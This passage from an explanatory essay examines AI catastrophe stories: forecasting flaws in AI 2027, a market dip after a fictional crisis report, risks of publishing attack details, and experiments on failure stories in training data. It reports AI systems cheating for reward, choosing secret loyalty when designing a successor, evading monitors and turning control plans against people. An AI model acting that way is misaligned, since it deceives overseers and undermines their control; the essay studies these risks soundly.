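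Reading the story may bias even independent underwriters. They could first estimate the probability of the outcome alone, such as a month in which grain shipments fall by half, and then read the story. If they gave the story a higher probability than the outcome, they would break the conjunction rule, and the agency could send the estimate back.

Nobody has tested the procedure. Carpenter and colleagues write that the best way to find out if it is useless is to try it. Checking it against real events would be slow, since a disaster with a 1 per cent annual chance is less likely than not to happen within 50 years. But an agency could find out in an afternoon whether vivid stories sway underwriters, by giving half the underwriters the story and the other half only its outcome.

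*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, concludes that there are few ways to assign probabilities to stories of AI catastrophe or compare their importance. Nuclear engineers have estimated the probabilities of reactor accidents since the 1970s by working out which combinations of small failures lead to a large one. They can list a reactor's parts and how each might fail, but nobody can do that for a general-purpose AI system. The European Union's code of practice tells companies to use "state of the art" methods but doesn't define them.

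Jackson and colleagues discuss a proposal to use Bayesian networks, diagrams in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it. These networks suit failure stories, whose later steps make sense only after the earlier ones. Experts still have to supply the probabilities, and they find it hard to give reliable ones.

### The models behind *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* came with statistical models that supported its dates. In June 2025 the pseudonymous blogger titotal published a long criticism of the models that estimated when AI would match the best human programmers. Titotal argued that the models' assumptions had little support and that readers were making life decisions based on shoddy toy models. jasmi.news summarized the charge as a dangerous illusion of certainty.

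One curve that titotal criticised shows the length of task AI can complete, with each doubling taking 10 per cent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes five months, the second takes four and a half, and so on. Even an infinite number of doublings would then take only 50 months, so the curve reaches any level of ability within about four years.

To see why this is a problem, suppose the goal is an AI that can do tasks that take a person 256 hours, or about six weeks of full-time work.

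| Length of task AI can do now | Doublings needed | Time if every doubling takes five months | Time if each is 10 per cent faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 8 | 40 months | 28 months |
| About one second | 20 | 100 months | 44 months |

A much weaker starting point adds five years on the ordinary curve but only about 15 months on the accelerating one. The date on the accelerating curve therefore depends mostly on the assumed acceleration and hardly at all on what AI can do today, which is the part researchers can measure.

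Answering for the team, Lifland accepted and corrected some of the errors. He still thought doublings could speed up, because going from one-month to two-month tasks may require fewer new skills than going from one-day to two-day tasks. That is a reasonable argument for some acceleration, but not for 10 per cent in particular.

Kokotajlo answered the general charge of false certainty by saying that readers need more scenarios. He told jasmi.news that people who can see a tree of different futures won't mistake one branch for the whole. More scenarios would probably make readers less sure of any single date, but Tetlock's exercises suggest that they might also lead readers to overestimate the likelihood of each scenario.

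The AI Futures Project admits that uncertainty is hard to show in a story. It would be awkward to write that "with 38% probability, the United States nationalizes AGI", and readers aren't told which details are guesses. The project recommends footnotes and supplementary material. But titotal's criticism was about supplementary material, so an appendix can also make a forecast look more certain than it is.

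Titotal's corrections affect the dates in the story much more than its mechanisms. If AI research speeds up five years later than the story predicts, a suspect system could still design its successor before anyone investigates. The dates still matter to readers, who will make different choices if they expect a catastrophe in two years rather than ten.

### What readers do with a story

The AI Futures Project thinks perhaps the biggest risk of writing a scenario is fixating on it. A government that used only *AI 2027* as a guide might protect AI companies from Chinese spies but overlook a badly made test. The project advises choosing policies that would also work in many other plausible futures.

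Some critics worry that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in three survey experiments with 10,800 people, published in 2025. Participants read news headlines about catastrophic risks from AI, its present harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. However, a long story might have a stronger effect than a headline that takes a few seconds to read.

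Kokotajlo told jasmi.news that AI companies might use *AI 2027* to raise money and go faster, or cite the Chinese rival in the story as a reason to neglect safety. He said the thought kept him up at night a bit, but gave no example of a company doing this. He defended the story by arguing that companies would find another excuse without it, and that the public needs to know where AI is heading. He compared staying silent to letting a bus drive towards a cliff because the driver might react to a warning by accelerating.

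If the first part of that defence is right and companies do what they want whatever anyone writes, the story can't slow them down either, and any benefit has to come through voters and governments. Warnings have also backfired before. In 2023 Sam Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else, because he had interested many people in it, helped DeepMind get funding and influenced the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing a critic, and Yudkowsky had written mostly arguments rather than stories, but OpenAI's founders did say they were worried about the dangers of AI.

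### Did a story move the stock market?

On Sunday 22 February 2026, the investment research firm Citrini Research published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, a story in the form of a market report from June 2028. In it, AI agents replace office workers, who then spend less. Companies lose revenue and replace more workers to save money. People can't repay their mortgages, and the financial system collapses. According to City AM's *Citrini Research report rattles markets as AI fears deepen tech sell-off*, unemployment in the story reaches 10.2 per cent and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, falls 38 per cent from its peak. The spending loop resembles the economic part of *Gradual Disempowerment*. Citrini called the story a "scenario, not a prediction".

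The next day the real S&P 500 fell by 1 per cent and the Dow Jones index by 1.7 per cent. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this might be the first market dip partly caused by a self-published work of fiction.

Some evidence suggests that the story contributed to the sell-off. Semafor's *Viral AI thought experiment drives tech sell-off* (2026) notes that the losses were concentrated in the industries the story described. Visa and Mastercard fell, and the story had said that AI agents would threaten businesses that depend on transaction fees. Small's *The Dow Dropped 800 Points* (2026) reports that the software companies Datadog, CrowdStrike and Zscaler each lost more than 9 per cent.

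But President Trump had also just announced new global tariffs, and on the Monday Anthropic released a tool for working with COBOL, an old programming language that many banks still use. IBM sells the mainframe computers that run much of that software, and its shares fell 13.2 per cent, their biggest one-day drop since 2000. Small lists IBM among the companies hurt by the Citrini story, while City AM links the drop to Anthropic's announcement. Citrini had also chosen companies that AI seemed likely to harm, so other alarming news about AI would have lowered the same share prices.

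The story probably had some effect, but nobody can tell from these reports how large it was. An analyst could estimate the effect better by comparing the companies Citrini named with similar companies it left out, and by checking whether prices fell before or after Anthropic's announcement.

The fall is also poor evidence that the economic loop is real, since an investor can think a story is nonsense and still sell because other people believe it. The trading firm Citadel Securities published a rebuttal within days. *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the firm said the story ignored basic macroeconomics.

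### Details that help an attacker

A detailed story of an attack can help someone carry it out. Carpenter and colleagues, whose example is a nerve agent attack on the New York subway, acknowledge that malicious people could learn from published scenarios or start writing their own. They add that a misaligned AI could also read the scenarios and choose something nobody had imagined or prepared for. They suggest keeping some of the stories private.

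The philosopher Jakob Stenseke goes further in *Counter-productivity and suspicion* (2025), giving two arguments against talking publicly about how to control a superintelligent AI. A misaligned system could use people's plans to defeat them, and the discussion itself could make humanity look threatening to it. In a summary called *Don't talk about the AGI control problem*, he says he found the idea silly at first.

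Stenseke accepts that stronger reasons could outweigh these, and there are strong reasons on the other side. A plan that only a few people have read is more likely to contain a mistake. A capable AI might work out the plan anyway. Secrecy would also make it much harder to tell whether a mechanism is new, because nobody can search private files for an earlier description. Two companies could each discover the same danger without knowing that the other had.

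Writers can avoid part of the problem by using the same deletion test that isolates a mechanism. The nerve agent story works without the name of the chemical, the route through the subway or how the attacker got into a laboratory. The writer can leave out these details, which an attacker would want most, and still publish the mechanism. This works less well for a story about an AI evading its monitors, because the mechanism itself may be the useful part.

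### Stories as training data

A published failure story may enter a future model's training data and influence how the model behaves, as happens to HQU in Gwern's story. Researchers have tested a simpler version of this danger.

In January 2025 Nathan Hu and colleagues at Anthropic reported training models on invented documents that described Anthropic's model Claude as prone to cheating for reward. The models became more likely to cheat, even though the documents discussed cheating without demonstrating it. Later training of the kind companies normally use removed the worst of the behaviour.

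In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested the effect from the beginning of training. They compared four versions of a language model with 6.9 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading systems. One learned from ordinary web text, and another from text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two learned from the ordinary text plus invented documents, about 1 per cent of the total, in which AI systems behave badly (for one version) or well (for the other) when the stakes are high. These documents included research papers, news articles, science fiction and film plots.

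The researchers then gave each model thousands of situations with a choice between a safe and an unsafe action. In one, taken from *AI 2027*, the model is designing its successor, as Agent-4 does, and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. The table shows how often the models chose the unsafe action, first in situations like those in the invented documents and then in situations the documents didn't cover.

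| Training text | Covered situations | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

A model that chose at random would score 50 per cent. The documents about badly behaved AI raised the rate of unsafe choices by only six points, and only in the situations they covered. That took an average of 2,780 documents per question, so one more failure story on the internet would probably make little difference.

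Removing discussion of AI had a larger effect. But the filter flagged about 9 per cent of the main training documents, including general discussion of AI as well as stories about evil machines, so the result can't show how much of the improvement came from removing failure stories.

All four models then had the same further training to make them helpful and safe. After this, the one trained on text about badly behaved AI chose unsafe actions less often than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that models may be easier to correct if they have already learned what bad behaviour looks like. But the harmful effect lasted in some other versions of the experiment. The good examples still helped most. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on them chose the unsafe action 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the ordinary model.

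The experiment used small models that answered questions with two options, and the researchers couldn't afford to repeat the training to see how much results vary by chance. The models also couldn't act on their own as the agents in the July attack did. The experiment doesn't test the loop in Gwern's story, where a model treats its own actions as proof that it is the villain.

The associations a text teaches a model may also matter. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic researchers found that models could become more broadly misaligned after learning to cheat in training. Adding documents that broke the link between cheating and bad behaviour in general eliminated the broader misalignment. Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AI failed to prevent a similar spread.

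Kokotajlo thinks writers should worry less about this. He told jasmi.news that if an AI would take over because it had read *AI 2027*, its developers understand so little of what they are building that something else would probably go wrong. He compared the situation to finding raccoons in the machinery of a moon rocket, where the engineers should remove the raccoons but the astronauts still shouldn't get on board.

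He is right that deleting a story wouldn't make such a system trustworthy, but stories are easy to filter out of training data. Writers can include a fixed string of random characters, as some AI tests already do, so that developers can find the text and remove it. This seems most useful for stories that explain how people monitor AI systems. Tice and colleagues think filtering may remain important for those stories, because a model could learn to recognize when someone is reading its reasoning.

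For other stories, adding good examples looks more promising than removing bad ones. Many of the helpful documents in the experiment showed an AI considering a harmful action and deciding against it. A writer could put such an AI in one branch of a failure story and base the character on the agent that refused to join the attack on Hugging Face.
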